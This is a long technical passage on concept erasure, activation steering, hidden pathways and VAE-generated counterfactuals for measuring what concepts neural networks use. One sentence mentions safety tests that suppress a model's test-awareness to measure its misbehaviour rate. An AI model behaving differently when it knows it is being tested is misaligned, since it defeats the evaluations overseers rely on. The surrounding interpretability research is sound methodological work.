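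Nonlinear erasers have the same problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes an encoder trained to lower a nonlinear measure of dependence on the concept while raising the same measure for the task. These aims conflict if the concept and the task are correlated.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) considers an ideal case in which a representation is independent of the concept, and a decoder can rebuild the input exactly from the representation and the concept together. The paper proves that, in this case, no other deterministic representation independent of the concept keeps more information about the input.

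Meeting both conditions does not make an edit perfectly selective if the data are correlated. In the 90/10 version of BARS, if we ignore everything except colour and orientation, the only representation that meets both conditions records whether a bar has the usual orientation for its colour. It is independent of colour, because nine in ten bars of either colour are usual, and together with the colour it determines the orientation. But on its own it carries no information about orientation, because nine in ten bars of either orientation are usual. A network that relied only on orientation would have to guess, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that colour mattered to it.

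A more practical remedy is to fit the eraser on a sample in which the concept and the correlated feature are independent, which makes β zero. Canby and colleagues did this for their validation probes. The remedy works only for labeled features, and it can leave little data. Balancing the 99/1 version of BARS would discard 98% of the images.

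## Does any input produce the edited activation, and does it matter?

Suppose a ReLU layer has two neurons, and an image produces the activation (0.3, 0.9). A colour probe reads only the first neuron, with its boundary at zero. Flipping the activation across that boundary gives (−0.3, 0.9), which no image can produce because a ReLU layer never outputs a negative number.

The rest of the network still computes a prediction from this vector. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies the first neuron's output by 2, the product is at least 0 for every possible image, but the flip makes it −0.6.

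Some flips give an activation that a ReLU layer could output. With the probe's boundary at 0.2, for example, the flipped activation is (0.1, 0.9). We then have to ask whether that activation has a *preimage* (an input that produces it), what the preimage looks like, and whether an intervention on the concept would have produced that input. A preimage could exist and look nothing like the counterfactual, so each question needs its own evidence.

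Whether a preimage exists depends partly on which inputs we allow. If a layer has more neurons than the input has numbers, most activations have no preimage. For example, a layer that turns one number x into (x, x²) can only produce points on a curve, and almost any edit moves the activation off that curve. Later layers of an image network often have far fewer neurons than the image has pixel values, so some array of pixels may well produce the edited activation. But most arrays of pixels look like random noise, which the generating process g would practically never produce.

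### An image that looks unchanged

In their appendix, Schrouff and colleagues write that no counterfactual input may map to the flipped activation, and that one that does might not approximate the do-operation well. In their experiments, they could find an input that looked identical to the original and mapped to the flipped activation, while the model's prediction stayed the same.

They don't name the model or the concept, or say how closely the activations matched. The closeness matters because if an input z has f(z) = a′ exactly, then F(z) = h(a′). An unchanged prediction would then mean that h(a′) = h(a), so the erasure difference was zero. That would be unsurprising if the concept were the colour of a bar and the network sorted bars by orientation. If the match was only approximate, F(z) could differ from h(a′), and we couldn't infer the erasure difference from the unchanged prediction.

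On either reading, an input can produce the flipped activation, at least approximately, even though the concept is unchanged in the input. For example, the probe can classify a bar as red while a person still sees a green one. Finding such an input is therefore not evidence that the flip imitates an intervention.

Finding a strange image that produces the edited activation a′ isn't evidence against the flip either, because a network can map many images to the same activation. The image with the bar redrawn in red, x′, might be one of them. If so, a′ = f(x′), and the erasure difference is exactly the effect of colour on this image, even if many strange images also produce a′.

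### Images that share an activation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, adjusted a source image to bring its activation as close as possible to that of an unrelated guide image. They let each pixel's colour values change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is barely visible. The network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 of 100 random pairs, and never gave it the source's label.

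The activations of the altered images also looked normal. In 71% to 91% of pairs, depending on the network, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in activation space. Two further outlier tests found nothing unusual. An analyst who saw only the activation would have no reason to suspect that it came from a picture of something else.

The guides were real images, so the target activations certainly had preimages. The experiment is therefore evidence about what preimages can look like, not about whether an edited activation has one. If the guide were a redrawn red bar, which is the correct counterfactual, the method would probably produce a picture of a green bar with almost exactly the same activation. So we can't judge whether an edit is good from the appearance of a single preimage.

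Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found the same weakness in a ResNet-50 and a way to reduce it. When they adjusted one image to match another's activation in the last layer before the output, the result still looked like the image they had started from. They then trained networks to classify images correctly even after the worst possible small change to the pixels:

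minimise over the weights: average over images of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ) ]

With these networks, the adjusted image came to resemble the target. Engstrom and colleagues could match the target's activation closely only by allowing changes to the image much larger than ε, the size of change used in training. Images with similar activations therefore tend to look similar in such a network, which makes a preimage more informative. Repeating the search by Schrouff and colleagues on a network of this kind would be a useful test.

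Restricting the search to natural images also helps. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) notes that earlier studies found the early layers of image networks to be largely invertible, which seems to contradict the existence of deceptive images. Its explanation is that deceptive images need specially designed noise, which is very unlikely to occur in natural images. Since g would hardly ever produce such noise, analysts who care about g can ignore most deceptive preimages.

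Even a natural preimage can differ from the original input in more than the edited concept. In the earlier two-neuron network, which stores colour and orientation as (±1, ±1), flipping colour along the difference of the class averages moved a green vertical bar to (−1.20, −0.76). The nearest activation that any bar produces is (−1, −1), which belongs to a red horizontal bar, an ordinary input with the new colour but a different orientation. If the flip had landed exactly there, the probability of "vertical" would have fallen from 0.88 to 0.12, although colour has no effect on this network's output.

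### Prompts and activations

Preimages are easier to analyse in language models because text is discrete. A prompt is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which compute the activation at each position from the token at that position and those before it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position in such a model. A map with this property is *injective*. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random weights at the start of training.

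For the proof, take two prompts s and s′ and consider the squared distance between their last activations as a function of the weights θ:

D(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

The model's components are *analytic*, meaning that a power series describes each of them near every point. D is therefore analytic too, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution then have zero probability of falling in the set where D is zero. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weights but almost never flattens it into a set with no volume.

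The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, so it doesn't cover ReLU. It also doesn't cover quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory, and it would fail if someone deliberately gave two tokens identical vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

They also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt from one layer's activations at every position. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that activation. It keeps that token and finds the remaining tokens in order the same way.

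This holds only for real text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary inputs, because many of their components can map different vectors to the same result. An artificial input can reproduce a model's output without resembling the original input. So language models also have deceptive preimages, but these are not text.

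If a text does produce an edited set of activations, it is almost surely the only text that does. An analyst could read it and check whether it is the counterfactual text, which isn't possible with image networks of the kind Sabour and colleagues tested.

### Why steered activations almost never have a prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no input text produces the edited activations. They study *steering*, which adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation at every position. A negative multiple gives the edit a − λv.

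They prove three versions of the result:

- If v is random, the edited activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt produces.
- The same holds if v is the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts, with at least two prompts in each group.
- If someone chooses v so that the edited activation matches another prompt's at one position, the activations at the next position almost surely differ.

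The condition of two prompts per group excludes the case of one prompt per group, where v is the difference between two natural activations and adding it to one of them can give exactly the other.

The proofs follow the same pattern as before. The squared distance between an edited and a natural activation is an analytic function of the weights, and Mishra and colleagues show that it is nonzero for some choice of weights.

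They also tried to invert edited activations with SipIt in three small models (0.5 to 1 billion parameters), using ten prompts for each of two steering directions. SipIt recovered every prompt from its natural activations. With the edited activations, it failed at the first token every time because no token came close to matching. They then forced the algorithm to accept the nearest token at each position. This usually recovered the original prompt, and the models responded to the reconstructed prompts as they had without steering.

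The theorem is less informative than it may seem, because it doesn't distinguish shifts that land close to the counterfactual activation from shifts that land far away. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and almost any shift misses all of them. Suppose a text without the concept has activation 0 and its counterfactual has activation 1. Shifts of 0.999 and 500 both end at points that no prompt produces, although the first closely approximates the counterfactual and the second is nowhere near it.

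The same reasoning applies to digital images, because their possible number is also finite. The "mapping" that Schrouff and colleagues observed was therefore probably close but not exact.

The accuracy of the erasure difference depends on how far the edited activation is from the counterfactual one and how steeply h changes between them. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. Their inversion test gives some evidence, since the edited activations were far from those of any token at the same position. But SipIt only covers prompts that line up with the original position by position. A counterfactual text with an extra clause near the beginning would not line up, so the test gives little evidence about how close the edit came to that text's activation.

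If the models in the safety tests described earlier satisfy the theorem's assumptions, no prompt produces exactly the state that results from suppressing test-awareness. The measured rate of misbehaviour may still be right, depending on whether the network responds normally in that state.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call an edited activation *divergent* if it falls outside the range of natural ones. They show that divergence is hard to avoid even when every number in the edited activation comes from a real input.

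Suppose the natural activations of one class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Combining the first coordinate of one point on its edge, c + (r, 0), with the second coordinate of another, c + (0, r), gives c + (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, some combination of this kind falls outside the shape. In such a box, the value of one coordinate doesn't limit the others.

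They also measured divergence in practice for three common edits: shifting activations by a difference of averages, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and copying part of an activation from another input. In each case, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

Divergence is *harmless* if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation a by a matrix W, adding any vector δ with Wδ = 0 doesn't change the result, because W(a + δ) = Wa. Erasing colour along the correct direction in the two-neuron network was harmless in this sense.

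Divergence can be *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive for natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with four neurons a₁ to a₄ that feed three units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75a₁ + 0.25a₂ + 0.5a₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(a₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)

The network assigns class A if the sum of the three is positive, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a class-B activation should make the network assign class A.

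| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class-B activation, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class-B activation, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the label to A, as intended. But the first does so only through u₃, which is zero for every natural activation. An experimenter who looked only at the label would think the edit had worked through the network's usual mechanism.

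Grant and colleagues confirm the diagnosis by moving the edited activation to the nearest point on the line between the two class-A activations, where u₃ is zero again and the label returns to B. The network gives this label even though the point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two class-A activations. No input produces this point either, so the correction replaces one unnatural activation with another, which weakens the check.

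Some edits also have effects that appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the example, a context signal can switch the label to a third class, C. For natural activations the signal must exceed at least 1.25, but after the first edit 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this effect.

Whether a divergence between edited and natural activations is harmful depends on what an analyst wants to conclude. Someone who only wants to control a network's output may not care which units produce it. The divergence matters if the analyst interprets the change in output after erasure as the concept's effect, because a hidden pathway's contribution to that change need not resemble any effect of changing the input.

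### The dispute over dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) started an earlier argument about hidden pathways. It studies *patching* along a direction v, in which an experimenter replaces one activation's component along v with the component from another input's activation. The paper shows that such patching can give the expected output even when the network doesn't use v to carry the concept.

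Their toy network turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2a₂ + a₃, which equals x. The first neuron is *disconnected* because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is *dormant* because it could change the output but is always zero. Only the third neuron carries x to the output.

Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the second one. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5. The patch uses the difference between the inputs in the disconnected first neuron to activate the dormant second neuron. The third neuron, which normally determines the output alone, stays at 1.

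The output is correct here only because the dormant neuron has a weight of 2. With a weight of 4, the network would still give the same output for every natural input, but the same patch would give 9. Methods that search for a direction by trial and error will tend to find the combinations that give the expected answer. Makelov and colleagues report such a case in the language model GPT-2. A direction in one layer seemed to encode the order of two names in a sentence, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes very little to the task. They call this an interpretability illusion and expect similar directions in many layers of this type.

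Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "interpretability illusion". They argue that there is no reason to expect natural activations to vary only in directions that the later layers use, so directions with a disconnected part are normal in networks.

They also criticise the test for illusions, which repeats the patch using only the part of v that the next layer's weights respond to. If the effect shrinks a lot, the test classifies the direction as illusory. In the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) is clearly sound, because the third neuron carries the number. But the part of it that the output responds to is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, rather than to 5.

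Rescaling this vector to length 1, as the original code does, removes the discrepancy because the output then rises to 5, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. Rescaling also raises the output to 5 for the illusory direction, so the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network, with or without rescaling. The test may do better in real layers, which have many outputs instead of one.

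Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. In the layers in question, patching made the model give the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the patch shifted the model's relative scores for the two names, which can change a lot without changing the answer.

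Both sides accept that a patch can give the expected output through a route that natural inputs don't use, and for measuring causal effects, this matters more than what it is called. They disagree about how often it happens in trained networks.

### Planted pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the problem measurable by building hidden pathways into four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

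ReLU(u · x − t)

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a fixed direction, and the threshold t is slightly above the largest value of u · x on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on every test prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. An edit that pushes x beyond its usual range can switch the unit on.

In one task, the model chose between "is" and "are". In another, it chose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen edited an activation to make the model give the opposite answer. Whenever this worked, they repeated the run with the planted units switched off. If the model no longer gave the opposite answer, the edit had worked through the wrong mechanism.

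They then tested whether an analyst who didn't know about the planted units could detect these cases. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The obvious method is to measure the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural one. On the "he" or "she" task, this scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing. The wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted units let a small edit change the answer, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. An edited activation is therefore not necessarily safe just because it is close to natural ones.

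In their own method, Liu and Chen record the range of values each neuron in the later layers takes in natural runs that end in the same answer. They then rerun the edited model with each of these neurons held within its range and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. The method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. They treat these scores as a sanity check, because they had planted exactly the kind of activity the method is meant to detect.

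They also planted pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination of values is unusual. On these, the method's scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, except for Qwen on the "he" or "she" task, where it reached only 0.48, no better than guessing. Detecting such pathways remains an unsolved problem.

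Training a direction to change the model's answer makes the problem worse. In Liu and Chen's "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of the trained direction's successes went through the planted pathways, as long as these pushed neurons outside their usual ranges. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers reduced this share to under 5%. Grant and colleagues propose a related penalty at the edited layer, which keeps the edited activation close to the average of natural activations with the desired concept values. A penalty on later layers is probably the better safeguard, because distance at the edited layer identified wrong mechanisms poorly.

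Liu and Chen also tested the models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied heavily on neurons outside their usual ranges. They then forced the search to avoid the most obvious directions, a restriction one would expect to push it toward hidden pathways. The search still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of those successes relied on such neurons. The exception was Qwen, where 49 of the 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task under the same restriction relied on them. The cause is not yet clear.

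This is reassuring only about hidden pathways that push neurons out of range. When Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to the planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron within its range. Trained models could contain many pathways of the latter type that the test would miss. The test also covers only some of a model's components, and only at the last position.

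The results don't settle the argument between Makelov and Wu. Liu and Chen edited the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Makelov and colleagues found their illusion inside a layer and already considered the residual stream less prone to it. But the experiments with planted pathways support their warning that a search for directions will use a hidden route if one is available.

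Liu and Chen's edits were also meant to replace one concept value with another. Erasure often moves an activation to a midpoint that natural inputs rarely produce, so hidden pathways may be more common there. Liu and Chen's method doesn't require knowing where a hidden pathway is, so an analyst could apply it to erased activations.

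## Generating the counterfactual input with a conditional variational autoencoder

If an analyst changes the image instead of the activation, every activation in the network comes from an actual input, so there is no question of whether it has a preimage. The hard part is then producing the right image. For BARS, a drawing program does this. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues approximate the generating process g with a *conditional variational autoencoder*.

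### Encoder, decoder and latent code

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The *encoder* compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, and the *decoder* rebuilds the image from z. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt image resembles the original. An ordinary autoencoder generates new images poorly because its training doesn't determine what the decoder does with a z that no training image produced.

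Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, solved this by starting from a model of how images are generated. The model first draws z from a fixed distribution p(z), the *prior*, which is usually a standard normal distribution for each entry. The decoder then turns z into a probability distribution over images, p(x | z). Nobody observes z, so it is called a *latent* variable.

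The obvious way to train the decoder is to make the training images as probable as possible. The probability of one image is

p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x | z) dz

This integral runs over every possible z, and with a neural network as the decoder it has no practical solution. The encoder narrows the search. For each image it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry of z, which together define a distribution q(z | x) over the codes that could plausibly have produced that image. Training then maximises

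E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction and is high if codes drawn from the encoder's distribution decode to something close to the original. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. For a single entry of z it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). An encoder that outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has a penalty of zero, but its codes carry no information. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.82. Training therefore favours putting information into z only if this improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the penalty.

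The whole expression is at most log p(x), and the gap is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes for that image. Raising the expression therefore improves both the decoder and the encoder, as *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains.

Gradient descent can't pass through a random draw, so Kingma and Welling write the draw as z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. All the randomness is now in ε, which doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the training algorithm can compute how a small change in μ or σ would alter the result.

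### Adding the concept and the class label

Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, gave both networks an additional input, the *condition*. In one experiment the condition was a quarter of a handwritten digit, and the model had to fill in the rest. An ordinary network produced a single, often blurred completion, while the conditional model produced different, more realistic digits for different values of z.

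Goyal and colleagues use the concept value c and the class label l as conditions. The objective becomes

E_q[log p(x | z, c, l)] − KL(q(z | x, c, l) ‖ p(z))

The encoder receives the image, c and l, and the decoder receives z, c and l. The decoder already gets the bar's colour from c, so also storing it in z would raise the penalty without improving the reconstruction. In BARS, z should therefore end up holding what c and l don't specify, such as the bar's position and width.

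Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) had already obtained this kind of separation in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*. They encoded an image of a handwritten digit, kept z, and decoded it with each of the ten digit labels in turn, which produced ten digits in the same handwriting. They could also change the digit in photographs of house numbers while keeping the style of the number. Their aim was to train classifiers from few labelled examples, but Goyal and colleagues use nearly the same procedure to explain a classifier.

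### Why fixing z imitates an intervention

In the structural model, g turns the concepts and the noise η into an image. The decoder replaces g. Its input c represents the concept under study, l represents the class, and z represents the noise and every unlabeled concept. The intervention do(C = 1) sets one argument of g to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. An analyst imitates it by decoding the same z and l with c set to 1.

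This works only if the distribution of the latent code z does not depend on the condition c. Sohn and colleagues let the prior vary with the condition, but note that this dependence is easy to remove. If red and green bars had different priors, drawing a code from each would also reproduce the other differences between red and green bars in the data, so we would be observing the colour instead of setting it.

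Goyal and colleagues say that they include the class label to get effects for each class and a better generator. A more important reason emerges from a little algebra. Suppose the decoder fits the data perfectly. Averaging over z then gives the true distribution of images with concept c and label l, so

E_z[F(decoded image)] = E[F(X) | C = c, L = l]

Subtracting the value for c = 0 from the value for c = 1 and averaging over the labels gives the adjustment formula, with the class label l as the only confounder. Without l, the same calculation gives the plain conditional difference. In the 90/10 version of BARS, a perfect generator without the class label would draw mostly horizontal bars for "red" and mostly vertical ones for "green", because most bars of those colours have those orientations. The estimated effect of colour would therefore be 0.8 for a network that ignores colour.

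A perfectly trained generator therefore does no more than adjustment. In practice, it has an advantage when data are sparse. In the 99/1 version, for example, the decoder can learn about positions and widths from all the bars and combine them with the rare colour. The generator also produces pairs of images that share a code, so an analyst can inspect what changed.

### The two estimators

Goyal and colleagues propose two ways to use the trained autoencoder. The first, *Dec-CaCE*, uses only the decoder:

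1. Draw z from the prior and choose a class label l.
2. Decode z and l twice, once with c = 1 and once with c = 0.
3. Run the classifier on both images and subtract the second score from the first.
4. Repeat with many values of z and average the differences.

The second, *EncDec-CaCE*, starts from a real image:

1. Encode the image with its concept value and class label to obtain z.
2. Decode z with the same label and the opposite concept value.
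3. Run the classifier on the original and on the generated image, and subtract the score without the concept from the score with it.
4. Average the differences over the images of interest.

EncDec-CaCE can estimate a concept's effect for a single photograph, or for only the photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Dec-CaCE can't, because the images it generates don't correspond to particular photographs.

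In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) distinguish interventions from counterfactuals. To predict the result of an intervention on a population, one draws the noise from its prior. To construct a counterfactual for one case, one must first infer the noise behind that case, which is Pearl's abduction step. Dec-CaCE draws the noise from the prior, while EncDec-CaCE uses its encoder for abduction and so depends on the encoder as well as the decoder. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) describes counterfactual images as harder to generate than interventional ones, because everything except the chosen attribute has to match the original.

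### Results where the true effect is known

Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier with three fully connected layers on each version of the BARS data. For the "horizontal" score, the table compares each method's result for colour with the true effect, calculated from redrawn bars.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | TCAV | Conditional difference | EncDec-CaCE | Dec-CaCE | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
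| 99% / 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.304 | 0.592 | 0.585 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.967 | 0.987 | 0.262 | 0.491 | 0.476 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.968 | 0.699 | 0.041 | 0.444 | 0.395 |

Dec-CaCE is within 0.05 of the truth in every row, while the conditional difference is too high by at least 0.3. EncDec-CaCE recovers about half the effect in the first two rows and almost none in the third. Goyal and colleagues describe its estimate in the 99/1 case as too low but still far from zero, although 0.041 is close to zero. With the mild 60/40 split, where the classifier ignored colour, both estimators correctly gave very small values.

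The TCAV column gives the fraction of images with a positive slope, whereas the other columns give differences between average probabilities. A TCAV score of 1.000 therefore does not overestimate a true effect of 0.585 by 0.415. The score means only that the slope is positive for every image, although Goyal and colleagues interpret it as attributing the classifier's decision entirely to colour. The high score TCAV gave colour in the 60/40 case is better evidence against the method.

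The revised version of the paper (2020) adds a test on coloured handwritten digits, where the digit is the class and its colour is the concept. EncDec-CaCE shows no comparable shortfall there. A harder test uses COCO-Miniplaces, the photographs with pasted objects mentioned earlier, where the scene is the class and the object is the concept. When the object appeared in 99% of the images of one scene and 1% of those of the other, the true effect was 0.694. Dec-CaCE estimated it at 0.651 and EncDec-CaCE at 0.345.

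These tests favour the method by giving it a label for the main confounder, which an analyst of ordinary photographs often lacks. The confounder is the class, which the experimenters correlated with the concept and which the autoencoder receives as an input. Plain adjustment, which compares the classifier's scores with and without the concept within each class, would have been a useful baseline. It would have shown how much of the improvement over the conditional difference comes from generating images and how much from knowing the class.

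### Faces, where nobody knows the true effect

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for attributes such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". Nobody can rerun the process that produced these photographs with one attribute changed, so the true effects are unknown. As a substitute, Goyal and colleagues use edits by StarGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that changes attributes in a photograph of a face. GANs learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

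DC-VAE, one of the revised paper's generators, builds on *Direct Optimization through arg max for Discrete Variational Auto-Encoder* (Lorberbom, Gane and colleagues, 2018). Their autoencoder can give each attribute a yes-or-no latent variable, so a user can turn glasses or a smile on and off. The formula z = μ + σε doesn't work for such variables, because a small change in the weights either leaves the value unchanged or flips it. Lorberbom and colleagues instead find the best setting of the variables twice, once for the original objective and once for a slightly altered one, and estimate the gradient from the difference.

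EncDec-CaCE matches the StarGAN standard on CelebA more closely than it matches the truth on BARS. But the CelebA result is weaker evidence, because two generators that learned from similar photographs can agree because they share an error. If most of the smiling people in the photographs also wear make-up, both generators may add make-up along with the smile.

*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) argues that a generator needs a causal model of the attributes, because an ordinary generator reproduces the distribution of the observed data, not the distribution after an intervention. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to classifiers trained on CelebA. They combine a causal model of the concepts with a generator that turns concept values and leftover noise into an image. Changing one concept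 can then change others before the image is generated, so the resulting effect is a total effect. Goyal and colleagues hold z and l fixed, so their estimators aim to measure a direct effect.

Bjøru and colleagues also report the *probability of sufficiency*. For yes-or-no variables, this is the probability that adding the concept would produce the prediction in a case that lacks both. If adding glasses changes the label to "yes" in 30 of 100 such cases, the probability is 0.3. Unlike CaCE, it is unaffected by changes in the score that are too small to alter the label.

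Later generators produce much sharper images than early autoencoders did. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many small steps, and lets users turn concepts on and off during this process. The system searches for a minimal change that flips the classifier's prediction. On CelebA, it flips predictions at least as often as earlier methods while staying closer to the original photograph. This explanation is useful, but it starts from a chosen change in the prediction and searches for an image that produces it, whereas CaCE starts from a change in the concept and measures the effect on the prediction. Success at flipping predictions is therefore not evidence that a generator estimates causal effects accurately.

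### Why EncDec-CaCE falls short

EncDec-CaCE compares a real image with a decoded one. Let x̂ be the reconstruction of x with its own concept value, and x̂′ the decoded image with the opposite value. For an image that has the concept,

F(x) − F(x̂′) = [F(x) − F(x̂)] + [F(x̂) − F(x̂′)]

The first bracket measures how the score changes when the image passes through the autoencoder, not the effect of the concept. Dec-CaCE has no such term because both of its images are decoded.

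Blur is an obvious possible source of error in the generated counterfactuals. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* attributes it to the training objective, which heavily penalises a model that gives a real image almost no probability but only slightly penalises one that also gives probability to unrealistic images. A model that can't fit the data exactly therefore spreads its probability too widely.

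But if blur only made the classifier less certain, it would lower Dec-CaCE more than EncDec-CaCE. Suppose real images score 0.8 with the concept and 0.2 without it, so the true effect is 0.6, and decoded images score 0.65 and 0.35. Dec-CaCE gives 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. EncDec-CaCE gives 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45 for images with the concept and 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 for images without it. On BARS and COCO-Miniplaces, however, Dec-CaCE is close to the true effect and EncDec-CaCE is far below it.

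In the 99/1 row for BARS, a conditional difference of 1.000 is possible only if practically every real red bar scores close to 1 for "horizontal" and practically every real green bar scores close to 0. If EncDec-CaCE used the same test images, their real scores were already at the ends of the scale, and passing the images through the autoencoder could move the scores only towards the middle. The first bracket is then positive or zero for red bars, and for green bars it is positive or zero after its sign is reversed. So reconstruction errors could raise the estimate but hardly lower it.

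The error must therefore come from the generated counterfactuals. If the codes of real images followed the prior regardless of the image's colour and class, decoding them with the opposite colour would change the score at least as much as Dec-CaCE indicates, by about 0.59, but the actual change was 0.304. So the codes probably depend on the image's colour or class, or differ from the prior in some other way that affects the score.

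The most likely explanation is that z retains some of the colour, though this is only an inference. The training penalty discourages this but doesn't rule it out. If z does retain colour, the decoder receives conflicting information when the analyst encodes a red bar and sets c to green, and it may produce a bar that the classifier still treats as partly red. A code sampled from the prior is less likely to conflict so strongly with c. An analyst could test whether z retains colour by training a probe to predict colour from the codes of real images.

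On COCO-Miniplaces, the scores of real images needn't be so extreme, so reconstruction errors might contribute too. They would lower EncDec-CaCE if decoding exaggerated the object's influence, for example by making the object look cleaner and more typical. The shortfall also doesn't seem to be inherent in pasted objects, because in the 99/1 test in the paper's first version, EncDec-CaCE gave 0.566 and the true effect was 0.611. How well the method works may thus depend a good deal on the autoencoder.

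The same explanation may apply to the results on the coloured digits, if that autoencoder separated colour from shape more cleanly. On CelebA, the absence of a shortfall means only that the estimates agree with those from another generator.

Pawlowski and colleagues have a remedy for reconstruction errors. Instead of using the decoded counterfactual itself, they add the difference between the two decoded images to the original:

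x′ = x + [decoded image with the new concept value − decoded image with the old one]

If the concept doesn't change, the bracketed difference is zero and the result is the original. The result also keeps fine details that the autoencoder can't reproduce, because they come from x. This formula applies when the decoder is defined with the same amount of noise for every image. It would help with blur, but not with colour that remains in z. In that case, the two decoded bars would look too similar, so adding their difference would change the original too little.

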